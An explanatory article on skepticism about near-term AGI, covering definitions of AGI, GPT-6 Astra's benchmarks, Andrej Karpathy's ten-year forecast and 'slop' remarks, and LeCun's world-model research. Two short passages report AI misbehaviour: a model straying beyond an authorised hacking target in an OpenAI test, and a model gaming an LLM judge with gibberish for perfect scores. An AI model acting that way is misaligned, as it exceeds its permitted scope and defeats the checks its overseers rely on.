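# Skepticism about near-term AGI among leading researchers, and the "slop" critique of generative AI

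## What do researchers disagree about when they say AGI is near or far?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. In September 2026 senior figures at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and at the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had arrived. A number of prominent researchers disagree. Some expect AGI to take many more years, some doubt that today's methods can produce it, and some regard the term as too vague to use in forecasts. They often also complain that generative AI now produces "slop", meaning cheap, generic or unreliable content made in bulk.

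Here, "near" means within about five years of the forecast, and a skeptic is someone who doubts that AGI is that near. A skeptic can still think AGI is possible and use current AI every day.

### How a language model is built and tested

Most of the argument concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pre-training sets most of them. Developers feed the network an enormous body of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to the next token, which may be a piece of a word). If it gave the actual next word probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a word it gave an even chance and 4.6 for a word it gave one chance in a hundred. The training program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction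 that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of words. The network learns much of grammar and chemistry this way, without anyone programming in the rules or facts, because they help it predict the next word.

After pre-training, a network is good at continuing text but unreliable at solving problems. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best when a computer can do the checking, as with formal proofs or code that comes with tests. Essays and business plans have no such checker, so developers rely on ratings from people or from another model.

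GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, went through both training stages on an unusual scale. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credits the model's abilities to large-scale pre-training combined with reinforcement learning on increasingly long tasks. The pre-training ran on more than 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation. For the first time at OpenAI, earlier models played a major part in supervising a new model's training.

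To turn a model into an agent, developers put a program called a harness around it. The harness shows the model a screen or a file, carries out the click or command the model chooses, shows it the result, and repeats. Astra can fill in online forms this way, or install a piece of software and test it. The model's weights ordinarily stay fixed throughout, so anything the agent learns while working is kept only in a record it can consult later. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an experimental feature of the company's coding tool that lets the model keep notes through a long session and search the earlier parts of it.

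A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that matters a great deal to the events of September, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the goal and the rules. ARC Prize, which made the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

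Astra's score on these games depended heavily on the harness. At its maximum effort setting, it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. A benchmark score therefore describes how a model and a harness perform together on a particular set of tasks. Using that score to support a claim about general intelligence requires a further argument, including a definition of general intelligence.

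### One model under several definitions

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the press briefing for Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that Huang made his declaration within a week. ARC Prize, whose test Astra had nearly solved, called the model a step change but declined to call it AGI. All three knew roughly what Astra could do, and much of their disagreement comes from how they define AGI.

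OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Two articles from the same day reported this definition differently. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) gave it as all economically valuable work, a far harder standard because a system that fell short in a single occupation would fail it. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gave it as systems generally smarter than humans, with no mention of work.

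Brockman's claim is unproven by the charter's definition, because the launch figures do not show whether Astra meets it. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, more than double the 18.1% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. But OpenAI's tables compare Astra with other models, not with human workers, so they cannot show that it outperforms people at most jobs. People also do much valuable work with their hands, whereas Astra operates computers.

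*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, bases its definition on cognitive ability instead of the job market. A system qualifies if it matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, so one that falls short could still earn a company a fortune. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, tests them separately, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored a little under 60%, with almost nothing for storing new long-term memories. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, but under this scheme mathematics can contribute at most a tenth of its total.

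ARC Prize defines AGI in terms of learning, as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can." Astra did remarkably well on ARC-AGI-3's measure of efficiency. In the more generous harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize still did not call it AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while its definition requires the ability to learn any human skill. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

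"Efficiently" can also refer to more than one quantity. Astra uses fewer moves in a new game than the median player, but building it took a great deal of computing power and far more text than that player has read. Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed after the launch for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, holds that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet; it would have read far less than a person and would learn better.

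Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI already exists. In 2023, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the language models of that year qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. According to Musser, he distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Predicting the next word well takes so much knowledge of the world that a model trained to do it can take on an open-ended range of requests. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, is not persuaded that even current models are AGI. He uses Astra and finds that it is faster than he is but does nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

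Finally, a forecaster can predict a specific event without referring to intelligence. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the company the goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a system that can carry out AI research projects by itself. Astra's predecessors helped supervise its training, which is a step towards that milestone but well short of it.

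Two people can agree on every test result and still date AGI years apart because they define it differently. By Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI arrived before this model. By Brockman's, this model is plausibly the first AGI, and by ARC Prize's, it does not yet qualify.

### Four kinds of skepticism

Researchers disagree partly because they define AGI differently. The rest of the disagreement is substantive and involves four separate claims that are often grouped together as skepticism.

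One disagreement is about timing. Some researchers think AGI will take longer than the AI companies say. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took this position in October 2025 when he said AGI was about a decade away. This position does not imply that the companies' approach is wrong.

A stronger claim is that current kinds of pre-training and reinforcement learning will never produce AGI, however long they continue. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known researcher to hold this view. He argues that language models lack a model of the physical world. Bach's complaint about how much data the models need tends to support the same view, though someone could agree with him and still expect that amount to shrink.

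Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that powerful AI will change work and the economy slowly, because organisations take a long time to adopt any technology. Someone could accept this argument and still expect AGI next year.

The remaining claim is that the term "AGI" is ill-defined or serves mainly to sell things. Its most prominent academic defenders are Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

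Different evidence bears on each of these claims. A jump like Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, counts against a long timeline and somewhat against the view that present methods are exhausted. It is barely relevant to the prediction of slow economic effects, because a puzzle score doesn't measure adoption, and it doesn't clarify what "AGI" means. The claims can also conflict. If the term has no definite meaning, then "AGI is thirty years off" is as empty as "AGI is here", so a critic who calls the concept hollow and also says AGI is distant needs to explain what is distant.

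### Is the concept fit for forecasting?

Gebru objects partly on engineering grounds. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific application because the application sets a standard of success and safety. A system meant to do anything has no such standard, so nobody can list every test it would need or properly certify it as safe. Bender's objection starts from language. In 2021, she, Gebru and two co-authors argued that readers supply much of the meaning they find in a model's fluent text, and so credit the model with an understanding it lacks. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "artificial intelligence" is itself a marketing term that lumps together unrelated technologies and lends them all the prestige of a mind, and that adding "general" makes the problem worse.

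This side can draw on the events of September. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026), a technology columnist who admires the progress in AI, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one. Brockman came close to conceding that the term is vague when he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks that Siegler quotes from the site The New Stack. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. An earlier agreement with Microsoft had given the term legal consequences, and a company can use a term more freely once it has none.

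Huang has an even more obvious interest in saying AGI has arrived, since he sells GPUs. TechSpot made this point in the title of its article on his second such declaration of the year, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The technologist Dwayne Monroe went further in his blog post *The AGI Inquisition* (2026), writing that enthusiasts now treat a simple request for evidence as a lapse of faith, and that Bender and Gebru are among the scholars facing a rise in online abuse. He also suspects that companies orchestrate some of the abuse, but he gives no evidence.

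A seller's motive is only a reason to check a claim. Huang profits if people believe in Astra, but ARC Prize ran its own tests, found the performance to be real, and still declined to call it AGI. Gebru's argument about testing is better, and it weakens any promise of "safe AGI" in the abstract. It is less effective against tests of specific behaviours in existing systems. OpenAI, for instance, gave its models a difficult or impossible hacking task and recorded how often they strayed beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Gebru could fairly answer that a thousand such results would still leave most of an open-ended system's uses unexamined.

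Forecasters can reply more directly by dropping the word "AGI" and predicting something observable. For example, before ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it hypothesised that action efficiency would continue to separate people from machines, so that even an AI that solved the games would need far more exploration than a person. Astra refuted that hypothesis under the terms ARC Prize had set, and no one had to define AGI to see it. Forecasters could also predict the arrival of an automated AI researcher. Siegler, who dismissed the declaration, says that models helping to train their successors are arguably far more important than any announcement about AGI.

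The reply does not answer all of Bender and Gebru's objections. Somebody still has to choose the milestone, and people will keep disputing whether reaching it shows anything broader, as they now dispute what a perfect score on puzzle games shows. "Automated researcher" can be as vague as "AGI" if nobody says which projects count and how much human help the system may have. But a forecaster can remove this vagueness in advance by writing down the task, the judge and the date, all of which a man who sells the chips leaves out when he says "AGI has arrived".

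## Why did Andrej Karpathy say AGI was a decade away, and what changed?

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still a decade away and described what would have to exist by then (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He was criticising an industry he had worked in, having helped found OpenAI and led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. Much of his evidence came from coding agents, and within about two months he had changed his mind about them. By May 2026 he was working at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

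### What would take ten years

Technology executives had been calling 2025 "the year of agents". Karpathy answered that it would be the decade of agents. He already used Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, every day and found them extremely impressive. But by an agent he meant something you would hire in place of an employee or an intern, and nobody was hiring these. He said they weren't intelligent enough, handled anything other than text too poorly, couldn't operate a computer properly, and had no continual learning, so they soon lost whatever a user taught them. He expected fixing these problems to take about a decade.

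The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recognized how much depended on this standard in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a blog post named after the interview. The day before, he had accepted 2025 as the year of agents, by which he meant models that run tools in a loop until a job is done. Coding agents of that kind had plainly arrived, but he agreed with Karpathy that there was still no agent that could replace a human employee.

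Karpathy's standard for AGI was higher still. He had kept the definition he remembered from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better. He complained that people now quietly drop physical work from it, and he guessed that work that can be done from home makes up only 10% to 20% of the economy. So the interview has two targets, a digital employee and a machine that can also do physical work, and Karpathy attached the decade to the first. He seems to have blurred the two soon afterwards, when he wrote on X that ten years ought to count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI" (quoted in Roytburg, 2025, *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*). A digital employee could easily arrive years before a robot plumber, and it isn't clear which he would accept as having met his forecast.

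Patel asked why ten years, and not one or fifty. Karpathy replied that he was relying on intuition from about 15 years of watching people in the field make predictions and seeing how they turned out. The remaining problems looked solvable to him, but difficult, and "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

Some of that experience came from his own work at OpenAI. In the company's early years, much of the field was training agents to play video games, which he came to regard as a misstep. His own project, part of an effort called Universe, tried to teach an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It failed because an agent that clicks at random almost never earns a reward, so it has little to learn from. Researchers first needed language models to give the agent some understanding of what was on the page. Karpathy concluded that people keep trying to build complete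 agents too early. That is a good reason to distrust a forecast of one year, but it doesn't show whether the right number is five, ten or twenty, and he didn't claim that it did.

### Ghosts and the cognitive core

Patel had recently interviewed Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who wants machines to learn from experience as animals do. Karpathy thought the comparison with animals was misleading. A zebra can run after its mother minutes after birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error, so the ability must come from evolution. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they train a network to imitate the text people have put on the internet. The result is less like an animal than a "ghost", a purely digital thing that mimics people. Karpathy called this step, known as pre-training, "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gives the network enough built-in ability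 for further training to work on.

Patel objected that the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to specify the brain's connections, so evolution must have passed on a way of learning, whereas pre-training passes on knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed. He thought pre-training both stores facts and builds general procedures, such as the ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. He suspected that the stored facts interfere with the procedures, because a model that has memorized the usual answer tends to fall back on it. That would explain why agents did badly on tasks unlike anything common on the internet.

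Patel compared how much information a model stores per token of training text with how much it keeps per token of a prompt. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, that leaves about 0.07 bits of storage per token. When the same model reads a prompt, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared what a model knows from training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory. This is why a model answers questions about a book much better when the chapter is in the prompt.

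He wanted researchers to remove most of what models had memorised and keep what he called the "cognitive core", the part that reasons, plans and looks things up when needed. He guessed that a core of about a billion weights could be very good, when the leading models of the time had around a trillion. He thought those models had to be so large because a random page of training data is mostly junk and the network uses its capacity to memorise it. Patel thought a billion was, if anything, too many, since one recent model with 20 billion weights already outperformed the original GPT-4, which he put at over a trillion. Neither man had an experiment in which removing knowledge improved reasoning. Karpathy said only that it might, and presented the idea as research still to be done, which is partly why it made his timeline longer.

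### One bit for ten thousand tokens

Karpathy's sharpest criticism was of reinforcement learning, which he called terrible, although he added that everything before it was much worse. In his example, a model attempts a math problem a hundred times and gets the correct answer three times. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including the tokens in any wrong steps along the way.

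A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only if the two outcomes were equally likely. If the chance of passing is *p*, the average information is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits, which comes to 0.19 when *p* is 0.03. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, a hundred attempts use a million tokens and yield about 19 bits. Pre-training provides far more feedback per token, because every token in the text produces its own penalty and correction.

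The training program uses those few bits to adjust the probability of every token in an attempt. In a simple version of the method, it subtracts the average reward, here 0.03, from each attempt's reward, so a successful attempt gets 1 − 0.03 = +0.97 and a failed one gets −0.03. It applies that same number to all 10,000 tokens. If the model spent 4,000 tokens on a false start, they get the same +0.97 as the steps that solved the problem. Karpathy described this as "sucking supervision through a straw".

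Reinforcement learning still works because mistakes tend to average out. A habit that appears in all hundred attempts gets no net push, since 3 × 0.97 equals 97 × 0.03. But if a bad habit appears in only ten attempts, and one of those happens to recover and pass, the net push is 0.97 − (9 × 0.03) = +0.70, so training strengthens a mistake. Over thousands of attempts luck matters less, and a habit that really lowers the chance of success becomes rarer. This makes reinforcement learning wasteful, but a company with enough chips can tolerate that. Karpathy acknowledged that the method can find solutions no human would have come up with.

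Karpathy argued that people don't learn this way. Someone who has solved a hard problem goes back over the work and decides which parts were good. The natural way to imitate this is to score each step separately, but a computer can't easily tell how good a half-finished solution is, so laboratories have tried using a second language model as the judge. In one case Karpathy described, the scores suddenly jumped to perfect, as though the model had solved all of mathematics. When researchers read the answers, they found that each began sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judge had never seen in training and rated at 100%.

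The researchers could add that string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the new judge would have other blind spots that the model would learn to exploit. Karpathy thought such a judge might last ten or twenty rounds of training, but not a hundred or a thousand. He wanted models to write reviews of their own attempts and learn from them, but warned that model-written material has too little variety to train on for long. He guessed that the field needed three to five more major improvements in its training methods.

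### The march of nines

His other reason for patience came from his work on self-driving cars at Tesla. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, a friend at Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, gave Karpathy a ride around Palo Alto that went perfectly, and he thought the problem was almost solved. More than a decade later, he said it still wasn't. Waymo ran few cars, had not yet made them profitable, and relied on remote staff to help them.

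Karpathy explained the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine failures in every hundred attempts, while going from 99% to 99.9% takes the same effort and removes fewer than one. A demonstration shows only that a system has reached the first nine, which is why he said demonstrations leave him extremely unimpressed. He estimated that his team at Tesla had covered two or three nines in five years. At that pace, a decade would add another four to six, though Karpathy did not make this calculation himself.

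Long tasks make the problem worse. If an agent must get 100 steps right and each has a 99% chance of going well, it finishes 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it finishes 90% of the time. (This assumes that it never notices and repairs a mistake, which real agents sometimes do.)

Patel doubted the analogy with self-driving. He argued that much of that decade went into teaching cars to see and to have some common sense about what they saw, and that language models already have much of that ability. Copying software is also much cheaper than building another car. Karpathy agreed about the cost and said that anything purely digital is "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. But he held that the models still had many gaps, and that errors in serious software can be as harmful as errors in driving, since a single security flaw can expose the personal data of hundreds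 of millions of people.

Another weakness of the analogy is that even if every nine takes the same amount of work, the nines come faster when more people, or AI systems themselves, do that work. Some tasks can also be done reliably without making the agent itself more reliable. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and a computer can check the result, three independent attempts will include at least one success 99.9% of the time, and the checker will find it. An agent writing code against a good set of tests can do something close to this, whereas a car can't take the same junction three times and keep the best attempt.

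### What he called "slop"

The most quoted words of the interview came from a discussion of nanochat, which Karpathy had just released. Using its roughly 8,000 lines of code, a student can work through every stage of building a small imitation of ChatGPT. Karpathy had written on X that coding agents were "net unhelpful" in making it, and Patel asked why.

Karpathy said that agents were good at code that occurs often on the internet, but nanochat was unusual. It trains a model on eight graphics processors at once, and they have to share the corrections each computes. Most programmers use a standard component for this. Karpathy had written his own, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added safeguards he didn't need, used outdated commands and made the code longer and more complicated. He got more from autocomplete, where he typed the first few letters in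 the right place and the model finished the line. Agents did help him with a routine report and with rewriting one component in Rust, a programming language he knew less well. For the rewrite, he had tests and a working version to compare against.

Patel pointed out that many people who expect AGI soon expect AI to speed up AI research, yet Karpathy, an AI researcher, was reporting that the models were worst at that kind of work. Karpathy agreed that his timelines were "a bit longer" because the models were not very good at writing code that nobody had written before. He then said that the industry was trying to pretend "this is amazing, and it's not. It's slop," and he suspected that fundraising had something to do with it. But he added that the models were amazing and still needed a lot of work.

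In context, "slop" refers to what coding agents produced when people trusted them with unfamiliar work, and Karpathy was complaining about companies that presented it as finished. He can't have meant language models in general, because he had just praised GPT-5 Pro, which he consulted about his whole codebase. Elsewhere in the interview he used the word for junk in the training data, for the lesson ChatGPT would give if you asked it to teach you AI, and for model output that "looks really good" even though, in his view, the model doesn't really know what it is doing.

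Press coverage broadened Karpathy's remark. In a story about whether he had popped the AI bubble, Roytburg reported that he thought AGI was at least a decade away, when he had said about a decade. Holmes made the same change in *A Reality Check on Agents*. In the headline of *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025), agents would take a decade "before they even work". Karpathy had said that they "just don't work" as employees, but the headline left out that qualification. By the following year, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* stated simply that he had called AI agents "slop".

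The newsletter Understanding AI gave a better account, describing Karpathy as frustrated with both extremes of the debate. Karpathy also placed himself between them. Schwarz quotes his post of 18 October, in which he called his timelines five to ten times more pessimistic than the talk at a San Francisco AI house party, but still optimistic compared with those of the "deniers and skeptics". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz invited readers to work out the partygoers' own estimate. If Karpathy's ten years is five to ten times as long as theirs, they expect AGI in one or two years.

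### From December 2025 to Anthropic

On 26 December 2025, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人*, 2026). He compared the new coding tools to a machine that aliens had delivered without a manual, and thought mastering them might make him ten times more productive.

He gave details in January. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English*, he had written about 80% of his code by hand in November and left 20% to agents, and in December the proportions swapped. He called it the biggest change to his way of working in about two decades of programming. (The Decoder's headline has him calling agents "useless" three months earlier. What he had told Patel was that they were not "net useful" on nanochat.)

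By the time of his January post, Karpathy had come to rely on agents, but he had the same complaint about bloat as in October. He wrote that agents would produce 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then shorten them as soon as he asked. They also still made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and he said anyone whose code mattered should watch them "like a hawk". He predicted a "slopacolypse" in 2026, a flood of almost-right material across code repositories, research papers and social media.

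In February, Karpathy said that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", as quoted by Willison. By this account, he had described the agents correctly in October, and they then improved. His forecast is harder to defend, because someone who expects a set of problems to take a decade should be surprised when one of them is largely solved in two months.

By March, Karpathy had agents working on nanochat itself. In his system, autoresearch, a coding agent runs hundreds of experiments with little supervision to find better ways to train the small model. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, adapted the idea to Liquid, company software that hundreds of people had been improving for 20 years. Willison reports that about 120 automated experiments made it 53% faster on its benchmarks. This job was much easier than designing nanochat because the agent had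 a speed score to improve and 974 tests to catch anything it broke. Still, five months earlier Karpathy had named AI research as the area where the models fell short.

That month he also said on the podcast *No Priors* that he had probably not typed a line of code since December, and that he was in a "state of psychosis" trying to work out what had become possible (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*).

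In May Karpathy joined Anthropic's pre-training team. He had told Patel in October that he doubted he could uniquely improve the big laboratories' work and would rather work on education so that people weren't left behind. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* reports that he would help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research, and that he expected the next few years to be "especially formative". He still planned to return to education eventually.

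Karpathy now works for Anthropic, which sells coding agents. That is a reason to read his later praise with some care, though he changed his mind five months before taking the job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published after he joined, reports that AI is speeding up the company's work and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It adds that AI cannot yet develop its own successor unaided. The code figure also needs care because lines of code are a poor measure of research, especially if Karpathy is right that agents sometimes write 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

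### What remains of the ten years

Karpathy has clearly withdrawn his claim that coding agents don't work, and he no longer prefers autocomplete. He also seems to have given up the view that models are of little use in AI research, since he built a system that uses them for that research and then took a job doing more of it. The second change matters because he had told Patel that the old view was one reason his timelines were longer, along with the march of nines.

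His view of reinforcement learning has also shifted. In April 2026 he explained why coding had improved so much faster than writing or everyday advice. Code comes with tests that pass or fail, which makes it easy to train on, and business customers pay well for it, so companies focus on it. He made the same argument in October, in a post about how few people have seen the strongest systems, which the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 covered in *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂，全世界只有5000人知道它有多恐怖*. So the pass-or-fail reward he had called terrible is a large part of his own explanation for the progress that surprised him. That reward still provides only a single bit of information, but he seems to have underestimated how far a company could get by collecting enormous numbers of them, at least where a computer can check the answers.

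Karpathy has left most of his other premises unchanged. His warning to watch agents like a hawk fits the march of nines, and in these later statements he doesn't retract what he said about continual learning, the cognitive core or economic growth staying near 2% a year. Computer use has improved since he made his argument, and GPT-6 Astra can now fill in forms and install software.

Karpathy gives no new date for AGI in the later posts and interviews. He had reached his ten-year estimate by intuitively averaging over several unsolved problems, and the one he knew best turned out to be much closer to a solution than he thought. Unless he has become more pessimistic about the others, his estimate should now be shorter than ten years.

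## Must a general intelligence learn from the physical world and from its own experience?

Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton both think that language models will not lead to AGI, however large they get, but they disagree about what is missing. LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world, so a system has to learn from video and other sensory data. Sutton thinks a system has to learn by acting and seeing what happens, not just by watching, and must keep learning this way for as long as it runs.

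LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to pursue his approach at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. The company raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

### What text leaves out

LeCun argued at a conference in Paris in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He has often supported this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second, which comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A large language model might train on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take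 someone around half a million years to read at eight hours a day. By this estimate, the child has taken in slightly more data than the model, almost none of it words.

Comparing raw bytes overstates the child's advantage, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next and most of the bytes repeat what came before, whereas people wrote the text to tell each other something. Children who are born blind receive none of the visual data and still grow up with ordinary human intelligence. LeCun can answer that they learn about space and objects through touch and movement. That is a good answer, but it means that the kind of data matters more than the amount. People know how hard to grip an egg, or how far a cup can stick out over the edge of a table before it falls, because they have handled eggs and cups, and they seldom write such things down.

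LeCun also argues that the method that works for words fails for sights and sounds. A language model chooses from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so it can give each one a probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Engineers could instead have the network draw a single frame and penalise it for the squared difference from the real one, but this produces blur. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and a pixel on the left-hand path will have brightness 1 if the ball goes left and 0 if it goes right. If the network predicts brightness *b*, its expected penalty is ½(1 − *b*)² + ½*b*², which is smallest when *b* = ½. The network therefore does best by drawing a ball at half brightness on each side, even though the real ball will go only one way.

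Modern video generators avoid this problem. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, so each run produces one sharp possibility, which may differ from run to run. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model of this general type trained on text, images, video and 3D scenes together. It can generate up to a minute of video, and the company expects it to keep improving as training uses more computing power. Runway's Praxis-1, released in November 2026, predicts video and a robot's actions jointly, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026). So generative models can handle continuous data. LeCun can still object that they use most of their capacity on details that don't matter, such as the position of every leaf on a tree, and that a convincing picture may have the physics wrong. But that is a claim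 about efficiency and accuracy, which has to be tested against rival systems.

His remaining premise concerns planning. A world model, in LeCun's sense, takes the current state and a possible action and predicts the state that would follow. CNIL, the French data protection authority, stresses in its explainer *From language models to world models* that this ability to envisage possible futures is what distinguishes his version of the idea. An agent with such a model can simulate plans and discard the bad ones. Without one, it has to copy what others did or learn from real mistakes, which can be fatal.

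Few people deny that planning needs something like this, but they disagree about whether language models already have it. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that it had built a model of the board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

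Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result when they trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. One network gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained roads that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Networks trained on random routes formed better maps than those trained only on sensible ones, probably because the random routes included more of the possible turns at each corner. This fits LeCun's worry about text fairly well, since people mostly write about sensible choices. The result also suggests that more varied data might fix the problem without a new kind of network.

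### Joint-embedding prediction and AMI Labs

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he set out in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It predicts a summary of the next frame instead of the frame itself. Call the present frame *x*, the next one *y* and the action in between *a*. A network called the encoder, *E*, turns each frame into a list of numbers, its embedding. A second network, the predictor *P*, takes the embedding of *x* and the action and guesses the embedding of *y*. Training reduces the squared distance between guess and result:

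‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖²

Because the encoder decides what goes into the summary, it can leave out the leaves and keep the oncoming lorry.

This freedom also creates the main technical difficulty. If the encoder gives every frame the same list of numbers, the predictor is always right and the penalty is zero, but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse and have tried many ways to prevent it. LeWorldModel, which LeCun, Lucas Maes and collaborators at the Mila institute and Meta published in 2026, needs only two penalties. One penalizes bad predictions, and the other pushes the embeddings to spread out evenly in every direction so that they can't all be the same. French Tech Journal describes it as the first JEPA to train stably from raw pixels in this way. It has only about 15 million adjustable weights and plans 48 times faster than alternatives that rely on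 much larger models.

To plan, a JEPA robot encodes what its camera sees now and a picture of the goal. It runs many possible sequences of actions through the predictor, picks the one whose final embedding is closest to the goal's, and carries out the first action. It repeats this search at every step, so speed matters. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, took about 16 seconds to choose each action. It had learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from just 62 hours of robot recordings. It succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else.

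AMI's own robot planner has a 70% success rate on pick-and-place tasks without additional training data, according to French Tech Journal. That is not an obvious advance on what the Meta group had already reported, though the tests may differ. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a larger improvement from a related system that learns to predict and to act in a single training process. Compared with earlier JEPAs, the system raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. At copying demonstrated behaviour, it was only competitive with established methods. JEPAs are therefore improving quickly, but these results do not show that they are better than the generative models LeCun wants them to replace.

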